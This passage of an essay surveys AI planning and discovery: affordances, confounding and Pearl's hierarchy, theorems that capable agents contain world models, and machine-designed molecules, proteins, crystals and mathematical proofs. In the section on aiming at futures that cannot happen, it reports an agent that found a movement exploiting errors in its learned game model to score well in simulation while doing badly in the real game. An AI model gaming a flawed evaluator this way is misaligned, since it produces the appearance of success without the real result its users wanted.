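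If the robot has no camera, no plan is certain to get it past the alarmed door, so the best plan depends on how often the caretaker bolts the door. If that happens one night in a hundred, the robot should just push. The robot used its knowledge of what is possible to list the plans, but to choose between the risky ones it needs to know how often the door is bolted.

### What a window catch can do

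Operators describe what an agent can do, which depends partly on what the objects around it can do. In *Actual Possibilities*, Sloman starts from the observation that people think about, and perhaps see, possible shapes, pressures and motions, and the constraints that link them. For instance, a window catch can turn and the window can swing, but the window cannot swing while the catch is across the frame.

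He considers this knowledge more primitive than attaching "possibly" to a sentence. Philosophers call a possibility that belongs to a thing *de re* and one that belongs to a sentence *de dicto*. The first can hold without the second. "The closed window is open" contradicts itself, so it is not possibly true, but the window that is now closed can be open, and someone who wants fresh air needs to know that.

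Representing what each part can do also helps with new cases. A catch that can turn on a window can normally turn on a cupboard door too, so someone who knows how the catch and the door each move can work out how to open a cupboard that nobody has built yet. This can fail if paint has jammed the catch or the cupboard leaves no room for a hand.

Sloman links his idea to the psychologist James Gibson's *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers that surroundings offer an animal. For example, a flat rock offers support, and a wall blocks the way. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson proposed the hypothesis, which he called radical, that the layout of surfaces may itself constitute what they afford. An animal would then perceive what it can do with surfaces by perceiving the surfaces themselves. If he is right, an animal could see that a ledge will hold it without first forming a belief about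 what is possible.

*Perceiving Potentiality* connects affordances with a dispute in metaphysics. Followers of David Hume, such as the philosopher David Lewis, held that the world is fundamentally an arrangement of qualities, so facts about what a thing could do must be explained in other terms. Their opponents take powers and potentialities as basic, and some use them to explain laws and causes. The dispute makes little difference to a planner, because knowing that "the catch can turn" is useful on either view.

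Roboticists have built learned versions of affordances. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model scores how useful each of a robot's skills would be for a request, a second network estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is, and the system multiplies the two numbers. If someone asks for help with a spill and no sponge is in reach, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, giving 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot looks for one. The success estimate depends on the robot and its position, as an affordance should. But it is a probability learned from attempts, so a low value for something the robot has never tried may reflect inexperience rather than an obstacle.

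### Why watching is not enough

Instead of operators that somebody wrote, many recent systems use a learned *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since people apply it to video generators as well as to models that predict the results of actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea to a controller by Jürgen Schmidhuber with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In their notation, such a model estimates

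P(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action)

A model helps with planning when it predicts what would happen if the system itself took an action. A model that has only watched people act learns what tends to follow their actions, which may differ from what would follow if the system acted.

Suppose a robot watches film of a worker, a relief valve and a pipe over 100 days. The pressure gauge is out of view.

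| Pressure | Valve | Days | Bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | opened | 40 | 12 |
| high | left shut | 10 | 6 |
| low | opened | 10 | 0 |
| low | left shut | 40 | 0 |

Opening the valve halves the risk of a burst at high pressure, from 60% to 30%. But in the film, the pipe burst twice as often when the worker opened the valve (12 of 50 days, or 24%) as when he left it shut (6 of 50 days, or 12%), because he opened it mostly on high-pressure days. Half the days have high pressure, so the pipe would burst on ½ × 30% = 15% of days if the robot always opened the valve, and on ½ × 60% = 30% if it never did.

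This is *confounding*, in which something unobserved, here the pressure, affects both the action and the outcome. More film would not help, because a plant with a faulty valve, where opening it raises the risk from 12% to 24%, could produce the same film, and there the robot should leave the valve alone. Seeing the gauge would help if the robot could assume that nothing else off camera influenced both the worker and the pipe. The robot could also learn the valve's effect by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to open it, because the coin does not depend on the pressure.

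Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). They distinguish three levels of question: which things tend to occur together, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For almost every causal system, even complete data at one level are not enough to answer some questions at the next. The exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard. Assumptions about what causes what can sometimes make those questions answerable.

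The pipe also illustrates the last level. Suppose experiments at high pressure confirm that 60% of pipes burst with the valve shut and 30% with it open, and then a pipe bursts with the valve shut. The experiments show only that opening the valve would have had a 50% to 100% chance of saving it. If opening the valve never causes a burst, then of every 60 pipes that burst with it shut, 30 would have burst anyway, so the chance is 50%. But perhaps the 30 that burst with it open are all among the 40 in every 100 that would survive with it shut. Opening the valve would then have saved all 60.

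McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to learn from their mistakes by using sentences of the form "had I done that, I would have succeeded". In a system of connected machines, McCarthy and Hayes could determine whether such a sentence was true by cutting the wires and rerunning the same machines from the same state, but this requires knowing all their rules.

### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent does well enough across a wide range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out approximately how its environment responds to actions. Such an agent therefore contains a model of its environment, which some researchers had doubted machines need. In 1991, for example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to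 it directly.

Their method is to offer the agent choices. Suppose a robot's pushes move a box straight 70% of the time, and otherwise the box skids. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways:

- press the red button, then make ten pushes, of which at most *k* go straight
- press the green button, then make ten pushes, of which more than *k* go straight

A competent robot presses green when *k* = 6, because the chance that at most six go straight is 35%, and red when *k* = 7, because the chance that at most seven do is 62%. The experimenter can infer a success rate of about 70% from the switch at seven out of ten, and only has to see which button the robot presses first.

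The general result concerns an agent whose chance of achieving any goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, for all goals with up to *n* steps in sequence. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points with 101 steps and 2.4 with 1,001. Even with δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to do only a tenth as well as the best possible, the error with 1,001 steps is at most about 7 points. Agents that reliably achieve only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a useful model from such an agent's choices.

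"Contain" here means that the information is in the agent's *policy*, the rule that takes a goal and a history and gives the next action. The agent need not have a separate simulator or consult one before acting. In the terms used earlier, the theorem shows that the agent has an implicit representation and leaves open whether it has an explicit one.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent can tell rare transitions from impossible ones. If a transition is impossible, its probability P is zero, so the error limit is zero and the recovered estimate is exactly right. But if P is 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and 101 steps, the estimate may be off by almost 0.005, so it could also be zero, as it would be for an impossible transition. Richens and colleagues point out that agents of limited ability may not need to learn unlikely transitions.

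The theorem also assumes a finite list of states, fixed transition probabilities, an agent that sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and an environment where every state is reachable from every other. The last condition excludes environments where mistakes can be irreversible, such as the workshop that could enlarge drone bodies but not shrink them, or any plant where a pipe can burst permanently. Since the states are given in advance, the theorem covers new routes between known states but not new kinds of state.

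Cifuentes (2026) removed two of these conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The result now covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and environments that the agent sees only in part. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. These extensions make the theorem more relevant to real systems, but it still assumes a competent agent and gives no method for becoming one. An agent that learned only from the film of the valve might never become competent.

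### Simulating alternative futures

To plan with a world model, a system proposes several sequences of actions, simulates each and takes the one with the best predicted result. It may simulate futures nobody has seen, so the accuracy of its simulations matters most where there is least data to check it. Errors also accumulate. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets nine steps in a row right only 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

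*World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested world models and commercial video generators on this kind of task. In one part, the systems had to show several futures from the same starting image, following instructions for an agent's actions or for changes to the surroundings. For example, a dry forest road had to become wet in light rain and then in heavier rain, while the car and the road stayed the same. Other AI models graded the videos. The best score was 72% for instructions to an agent and 52% for changes to the surroundings.

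Long sequences were also difficult. Over nine rounds of instructions, the consistency score of WAN 2.1, an open video generator, fell from about 90% to 30%. No system scored above 65% on either measure of long simulations.

In the planning tests, OpenAI's o3 model proposed actions for a robot, a world model simulated their results, and o3 chose the action whose predicted result looked closest to the goal. People then judged whether the whole plan succeeded. The table converts the reported percentages into the number of extra tasks solved, compared with o3 alone:

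| World model | Household tasks (out of 15) | Tabletop tasks (out of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | +4 | +11 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −1 | +5 |
| Cosmos 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 0 | +2 |

PAN was the only simulator that clearly helped on both. The team that built PAN also designed the benchmark, and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that most of these simulators added little. But PAN's advantage fits the valve example. It followed instructions much better than WAN 2.1, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to PAN's training on actions paired with the states that followed, whereas WAN 2.1 learned from ordinary video.

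### Aiming at futures that cannot happen

When a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, it increases the effect of errors in its world model. Suppose a model rates 99% of plans correctly but greatly overrates the other 1%. A plan picked at random has a one in a hundred chance of being overrated. A planner that compares 1,000 plans will rank about ten overrated ones at the top and choose one of them.

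David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018 when they trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a video game. In one version, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,090 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Making the model's predictions more random largely closed this loophole, and the agent then lasted about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the game.

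Some planners have a network propose a target, such as an image of the robot at the far side of a room, and then try to reach it. If the target is unreachable, the agent may chase it indefinitely. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Mingde Zhao, Tristan Sylvain and colleagues propose adding an evaluator that estimates whether the agent could reach each target and rejects those it judges unreachable. The evaluator learns from both the agent's experience and the network's proposed targets. The proposed targets are important because the agent has only visited reachable states, so its experience contains no examples of unreachable ones.

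In their experiments, this reduced the pursuit of impossible targets and improved performance. But a learned evaluator could reject a good target because it is unfamiliar. If it had seen the box only at the window and the door, it might reject a target with the box in the centre of the room. A planner with correct operators could show that this target is possible by producing the three steps.

### An exact simulator, poorly used

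McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into an *epistemological* part, which represents the world so that the solution follows from the facts, and a *heuristic* part, which finds the solution. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) in effect tested the heuristic part alone in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. Nine models that handle images and text could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes, moving through a house, handling objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

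The simulator made no prediction errors, yet average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 35% to 27%. The simulator did help in some cases, such as on the frozen lake, where GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%.

Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 called it in 21% of tasks and one small Qwen model in 7%. Llama 4 Maverick, however, called it in more than 99% and did worse than without it. When Qian and colleagues required all the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Models that called the simulator more often also tended to do worse, perhaps because they called it repeatedly when they were already struggling.

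GPT-5 was the newest of the nine models tested, and none were Claude or Gemini models, so current agents may well use a simulator better. The reasons for failure are still informative, although GPT-4o, one of the models tested, helped to classify them. Agents got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. They also tended to simulate one favoured guess and treat the result as confirmation, much as the three-year-olds imagined one place for the hidden coin and then believed it was there.

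Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare them. The planning loop in *World Reasoning Arena* already does this, but it gave consistent gains only with PAN. Comparing possibilities therefore seems to help only if the simulations are good enough to distinguish them.

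## Designs and hypotheses produced before any instance

An agent with an unreliable simulator may never learn which of its untried plans would have worked. Chemists, engineers and mathematicians can find out whether a proposal works by making the molecule, testing the part or checking the proof, so the records from these fields are some of the best evidence on whether machines can propose things that have never existed. For each system, it helps to know what people specified in advance, what the system learned, how its proposals were checked, how much the successes differed from known cases and what share of the proposals worked.

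### Molecules with a recipe

Many systems that design molecules write them in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a string of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, and dimethyl ether is COC. A *chemical language model* trains on the strings of known molecules and then writes new strings, much as a text model writes sentences. *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* cites an estimate of up to 10⁶⁰ possible molecules.

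Without further constraints, such models often propose molecules that are unstable or that nobody can make, according to the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*. Some also keep producing compounds that resemble each other or their training data.

A molecule may obey the bonding rules and still be one that a chemist can't make, just as the workshop could not get to some drone designs from its current one. To make a molecule, a chemist needs a *route*, a series of reactions that starts from chemicals she can buy. Some generators therefore build every molecule from lists of purchasable chemicals and reliable reactions, so that each proposal comes with a route.

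*SynCoGen* (2025) defines over a billion molecules using only 93 parts and 19 reactions. Four successive reactions can join five parts, and there are 93⁵, or about seven billion, ordered choices of five parts, although many parts do not react with each other. With 378 parts and 26 reactions, the total exceeds a trillion.

*Efficient and Programmable Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2025) estimates that about 85% of the routes work if a supplier has validated the parts and reactions, so the lists overgenerate only mildly.

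Generators without such lists can lose far more of their proposals. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues at MIT used two of them to search for new antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* reports that the team generated over 36 million candidates and tested 24, of which seven were active. MIT News reported in August 2025 that the team had picked 80 candidates from one batch, but suppliers could make only two of them. From a second batch, the team made and tested 22 of about 90.

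Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SyntheMol-RL*, kept to listed parts and reactions. They first tested about 10,700 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and trained a network to predict which compounds would stop its growth. Another network learned to predict whether a compound dissolves in water. Their system then repeated a simple cycle:

1. Choose two or three parts.
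2. Join them with a listed reaction.
3. Score the product with both networks.
4. Use the score to improve the next choice of parts.

The parts and reactions define 46 billion compounds, too many to score one by one. Guiding the search with a learned model made it practical, because the model could generalize from one part to chemically similar parts.

Swanson and colleagues made 79 of the system's designs. Thirteen were potent against the bacterium in the laboratory, and seven of those were structurally unlike known antibiotics. One of the seven, synthecin, stopped a drug-resistant strain from growing in infected wounds in mice. An older version of the system, which learned about each part separately, produced no potent compounds. Screening a library of compounds with the networks yielded two potent ones.

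The success rate was 16% (13/79), compared with 29% (7/24) for Krishnan's team. These rates don't show that free invention works better, because the teams used different tests and Krishnan's 24 compounds had survived a much harsher selection. The earlier losses are more informative. When suppliers can make only two of 80 candidates, a laboratory never finds out whether the other 78 would have killed anything.

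A score for how easy a molecule is to make is a poor substitute for a route to making it. *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025) tested several generators with AiZynthFinder, a program that searches for such routes. The program found none for the molecules from a generator that assembles fragments freely. When this generator was also rewarded for a standard ease-of-synthesis score, it achieved the best average score, but AiZynthFinder still found few routes for its molecules. It found many more for molecules from generators that used listed reactions.

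The lists also omit most possible molecules, since forty-six billion is a tiny fraction of 10⁶⁰. SyntheMol-RL cannot generate a molecule that needs a reaction missing from its list, however good an antibiotic it would be.

### A general-purpose model designs proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a chain of 60 has 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences. Nearly all of them are useless. Unlike a list of reliable reactions, the list of amino acids gives a designer almost no guidance, so most of the knowledge needed to design a protein has to come from elsewhere.

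OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests of designs from GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model. In the main experiment, the model received the structures of five target proteins, each marked to show where a small new protein should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then proposed amino acid sequences to fit the shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

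Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) breaks this down into 18 successes for one target, then 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. It also gives the results of the other experiments, in which GPT-6.2 had more or less of a known protein to start from:

| What the model designed | Bound / tested | Share |
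|---|---|---|
| new shapes for five targets | 35 / 322 | 11% |
| sequences for three new shapes | 14 / 107 | 13% |
| new sequences for known binding proteins | 109 / 189 | 58% |
| changes to therapeutic antibodies | 179 / 272 | 66% |
| new binding loops for known small antibodies | 128 / 182 | 70% |

Success rates seem to fall as the designs move away from known cases, but the experiments also used different targets, which greatly affect the success rate. In the third row, 85% of the designs for one target worked, compared with only 14% for another.

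The 11% is the result for the whole set of programs, not for GPT-6.2 alone. OpenAI acknowledges that the original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates for that model, which specialises in designing protein shapes, though these rates depend on how strictly designers filter candidates before testing them. In computer tests of designing a protein around a given piece, 43.7% of the designs from a newer internal OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

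UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* mentions that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is two sequences that the model proposed for one of the new shapes. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The model could not have copied both from a single known protein, although each might resemble a different one.

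Even so, these designs are strong evidence against the view that a machine needs a written list of possible cases before it can propose a new one, since the only list here was the alphabet. But people supplied the targets and the laboratory test, which was needed to identify the 35 proteins that worked.

### A crystal that may not have been new

Microsoft's MatterGen, which Claudio Zeni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a diffusion model that designs crystals. It starts with random atoms in a repeating cell and gradually adjusts the kinds of atoms, their positions and the shape of the cell. Microsoft trained it on about 600,000 structures that calculations predict to be stable.

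To test it in the laboratory, the researchers asked for materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed materials, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target.

The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the material was already known. MatterGen had placed tantalum and chromium in separate positions in the crystal, but in the sample the two metals were mixed at random over the same positions. Chemists had reported a mixed compound of this kind in the 1970s, and Juelsholt said it was in MatterGen's training data.

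If he is right, the ordered crystal that MatterGen described may still have no instance, and the crystal made in the furnace was not new. The measurement would still show that MatterGen can be used to design for a chosen property with reasonable accuracy, but one case is little evidence of how often its new crystals can exist. The case also shows that counting novel designs requires deciding when two descriptions refer to the same thing.

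### Showing a generator what fails

Engineers can often use a simulation or a formula to get reliable examples of designs that fail. A generator trained only on good designs has no examples showing where the limits are. If every beam in its training data is at least 4 cm thick, it may well produce one of 3.8 cm, because that is close to many good examples. Adding a single 3.9 cm beam, labeled as collapsed, would show that the limit is above 3.9 cm.

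Lyle Regenwetter and colleagues tested this idea in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2024). They trained models on invalid designs as well as valid ones. The problems included designing ship hulls within hydrodynamic limits and vehicles within crash safety limits. In the best cases, the models produced invalid designs one sixth as often as ordinary generators did and needed one eighth as much data.

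A generator can also avoid violations by repeating one safe design, so the researchers measured how closely the range of outputs matched the range of real designs. In 12 of 14 problems, no other method they tried was better at balancing this match with obeying the rules. The theorems about negative examples assumed labels that eventually cover every case, but these results suggest that a limited number can already help a lot.

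In *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a generator that had learned from a large collection of SMILES strings and trained it further on separate sets of molecules that chemists could and could not synthesise. Over 95% of its output then counted as synthesisable, although the generator had no built-in list of reactions.

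This avoids some of the inflexibility of a fixed list. But "nobody can make this molecule" is a less reliable label than "this beam collapsed". If it means only that a program found no route, a better program or a new reaction might still provide one.

### Searching for mathematical constructions

Mathematical checks cost less than laboratory experiments and are more conclusive. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses such checks. People supply a starting program and a function that scores its results. A language model proposes changes to the program, the function scores each new version, and the system keeps the best ones to modify further.

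One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The standard method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices brings the total down to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out the algebra.

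DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Its design resembles DreamCoder's, but its language model had already learned from a vast amount of human code and mathematics, so it did not have to build its own library from simple operations.

This method suits problems where a good answer has a high score and slightly worse answers have slightly lower ones. In other problems, the goal is to find out whether a single strange object exists. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a certain kind of map built from polynomials can always be reversed by another such map. In one dimension this is easy to see, because a polynomial with a constant, nonzero slope is a straight line such as *y* = 3*x* + 2, which can be reversed with *x* = (*y* − 2)/3. In higher dimensions the Jacobian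 determinant takes the place of the slope.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved the conjecture in July 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. They found a map from three-dimensional space to itself that has a constant, nonzero determinant but cannot be reversed. The conjecture said that such maps were impossible, and The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out that one valid counterexample is enough to disprove it. The asymmetry that Sloman described for physics also holds here.

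### An operator that nobody had met

The invariant subspace problem was also about whether a strange object exists, but the object is infinite, so nobody can settle the question by multiplying it out.

A linear transformation of a space often leaves some smaller part of it in place. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, the transformation always maps at least one line into itself. For example, a quarter turn of the plane moves every ordinary line, but it maps the complex line through (1, −i) into itself. The turn sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), so it sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is i times (1, −i).

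In ℓ², the space of infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, a linear operator may map no line into itself. One example is the shift that turns (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) into (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …). But the shift does map the set of all sequences that begin with 0 into itself, and this set is called an *invariant subspace*. The problem is whether every *bounded* linear operator on ℓ², one that stretches nothing by more than some fixed factor, has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

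The subspace also has to be *closed*, meaning it contains the limits of its own sequences. Without this requirement, the question is easy. We can start with any nonzero vector, apply the operator to it repeatedly, and collect every finite combination of the results. The operator maps this collection into itself, and it is never the whole of ℓ², but it may not be closed.

Much of the early evidence suggested that every operator on ℓ² has an invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators, a large class, always have invariant subspaces. Victor Lomonosov extended the result to many more operators in 1973. Per Enflo and Charles Read later found operators without invariant subspaces, but only in spaces more general than ℓ². In 2013 Carl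 Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on ℓ² has one, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Enflo posted an argument for the same conclusion in 2023.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page proof, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, each of which extends a *nilpotent* operator on a finite-dimensional space, with the spaces growing larger along the sequence. (Applying a nilpotent operator enough times turns everything into zero.) The proof then assumes that the limit has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

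Every simpler operator in the series has an invariant subspace, because it agrees with a nilpotent operator on some finite-dimensional space and so maps that space into itself. No collection of these operators could therefore include an instance of what the proof was about, an operator without an invariant subspace. A consistent description of the laser left open whether one could exist until Maiman built one, but for an operator, proving that something fits the description is enough to establish that it exists.

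The construction did closely resemble an operator that OpenAI had recently produced, which has no *hyperinvariant* subspace. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the original maps it into itself, and two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. OpenAI's result is weaker, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace can still have ordinary invariant subspaces. OpenAI kept the blocks of its construction apart with projections that commute with the operator, and the range of any such projection is an invariant subspace. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through tiny disturbances. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Claude read OpenAI's draft on 5 November and had its proof on 14 November.

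### Sloman on necessity

These results bear directly on Sloman's argument in *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* (2017) that networks that learn from statistics cannot explain how anyone recognises that something is necessary or impossible. A child who tries to share seven marbles equally among several friends, with more than one marble each, may fail many times before she sees that it cannot be done, because seven is prime. In Sloman's view, more failures could never give her this insight, since necessity and impossibility "are not degrees of probability".

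The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difference. It is the claim that all the zeros of a function describing how prime numbers are distributed lie on one line, apart from some that are easy to locate. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but this did not prove that there could be none. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain the software for checking such proofs certified the proof as correct the next day.

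Sloman wrote that statistics-based learning mechanisms "could not discover impossibilities and necessary truths". This is now false if it covers whole systems that combine a trained network with a proof checker. Whether it is true of the network alone depends on how much the network, rather than the proof checker, contributed to the discoveries.

The checker was Lean, which requires even the steps that a mathematician would skip as obvious, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. It accepts a theorem only if each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. These rules define an explicit space of proofs, and a simple program could in principle list proofs until it reached the right one. But if a proof has 100 steps with 20 plausible choices at each, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. The rules determine which proofs are valid but help very little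 in finding one, so most of the credit for finding the proof belongs to the network and the people who directed it.

Checking each step improves reliability more as proofs get longer. Suppose a network gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step proof without a mistake, so a few tries may be enough. For a 10,000-step proof, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a checker rejects each bad step at once, so the network can retry it, the same network needs only about 10,100 step attempts to finish the longer proof.

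For this reason, the five-page proof about invariant subspaces is better evidence of what the network can do than the Riemann proof, though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the short proof, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published an explanation of it. Its Lean version has fewer than 4,000 lines, compared with 17 million for the Riemann proof. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that he expects to be convinced by the Riemann proof because of the computer verification, but that he does not understand it yet.

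Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addressed this by expanding every definition in Anthropic's files. The statement was about the right kind of space and about closed subspaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof separately, and three checkers accepted it. When they deleted "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as it should, because the altered statement is false.

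A network that writes valid proofs does not answer Sloman's question of how brains recognize what is necessary or impossible. Ancient geometers discovered necessary truths more than two thousand years before anyone invented modern logic, apparently by reasoning about diagrams. Young children seem to understand that two solid rings cannot become linked just by moving around. Sloman said in 2017 that theorem provers working from logical axioms gave no evidence of doing the same thing.

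But that question is about explaining minds. For building a machine, the evidence is that a network can learn to produce proofs of necessity without a separate faculty for grasping necessity, if it has a language for expressing them. The network had to find the argument itself, though a checker makes the result trustworthy and is essential for very long proofs.

What a network has learned about frequencies can still hinder it. Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's, connected with the Riemann zeta function, that Claude at first doubted. The company suggests that Claude had learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. Claude needed some encouragement to complete the work. Most announced solutions to famous problems are wrong, so the doubt was a reasonable forecast, but it was no reason to think that the proof was impossible.

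### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Most scientific hypotheses can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write research proposals, and had a language model write others on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know which were which rated the model's proposals more novel, at an average of 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale.

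Si and colleagues generated 4,000 ideas with the model, but only about 200 were not duplicates. By the measures used earlier for language generation, most of the ideas were valid as proposals, but they covered a narrow range.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, then wrote a short paper about the outcome. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from the model or a human. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

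A proposal can be surprising and consistent without being good, just as a molecule can score well in a calculation without having a synthesis route. The first reviewers could judge only whether an idea was conceivable and looked promising, while the second group saw experiments, which exposed weak comparisons and the absence of expected effects. The final ranking is uncertain with 43 projects, but the larger drop in scores for the model's ideas is a clear reason to be wary of evaluations that stop at the proposal.

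The model in those studies dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones, so newer models might do better. But research ideas still take much longer to check than proofs. A system working on a proof can discard thousands of bad attempts in an afternoon, while a researcher may need weeks to find out that one idea does not work.

### Training that stops before the discovery

When a model proposes a hypothesis that turns out to be right, the answer may have been in its training data. One way to rule this out is to train a model only on text from before the discovery and test whether it proposes the same hypothesis.

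In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues produced hypotheses of this kind on a modest scale. Their program read 3.3 million abstracts about materials and gave each word a position in space, so that words used in similar contexts ended up close together. The names of some materials were close to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, although none of the abstracts mentioned studying them for that purpose. To test whether this closeness could predict later research, the researchers retrained the program on abstracts published up to a given year and checked its top 50 predictions against later studies. Scientists were about eight times as likely to study these materials for thermoelectric use within five years as they were to study randomly chosen ones.

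So a program that learns only which words occur in similar contexts can identify untested cases. But people already had the concept of a thermoelectric and the names of the materials, and the program only suggested which of those materials to test as thermoelectrics. The test also measured which materials scientists chose to study next, which is not quite the same as which ones work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version. Someone would train a model on nothing written after 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A group at the University of Zurich announced in 2025 that it had trained language models on text that stops in 1913, so training such a model seems feasible. But much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models use, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little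 to learn from. A success could also mislead, because later editions with old dates on them might reveal the theory to the model, as might an experimenter who knows the theory and asks leading questions.

Open problems in mathematics avoid most of these difficulties because nobody has written down the answer. Claude could not have read that an operator on ℓ² lacks invariant subspaces, but it did read OpenAI's related construction nine days before it had the proof. The result is therefore a good test of whether a model can go beyond the available answers, though it is less useful for judging how far a model can go without a recent hint.

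### Keeping rival explanations apart

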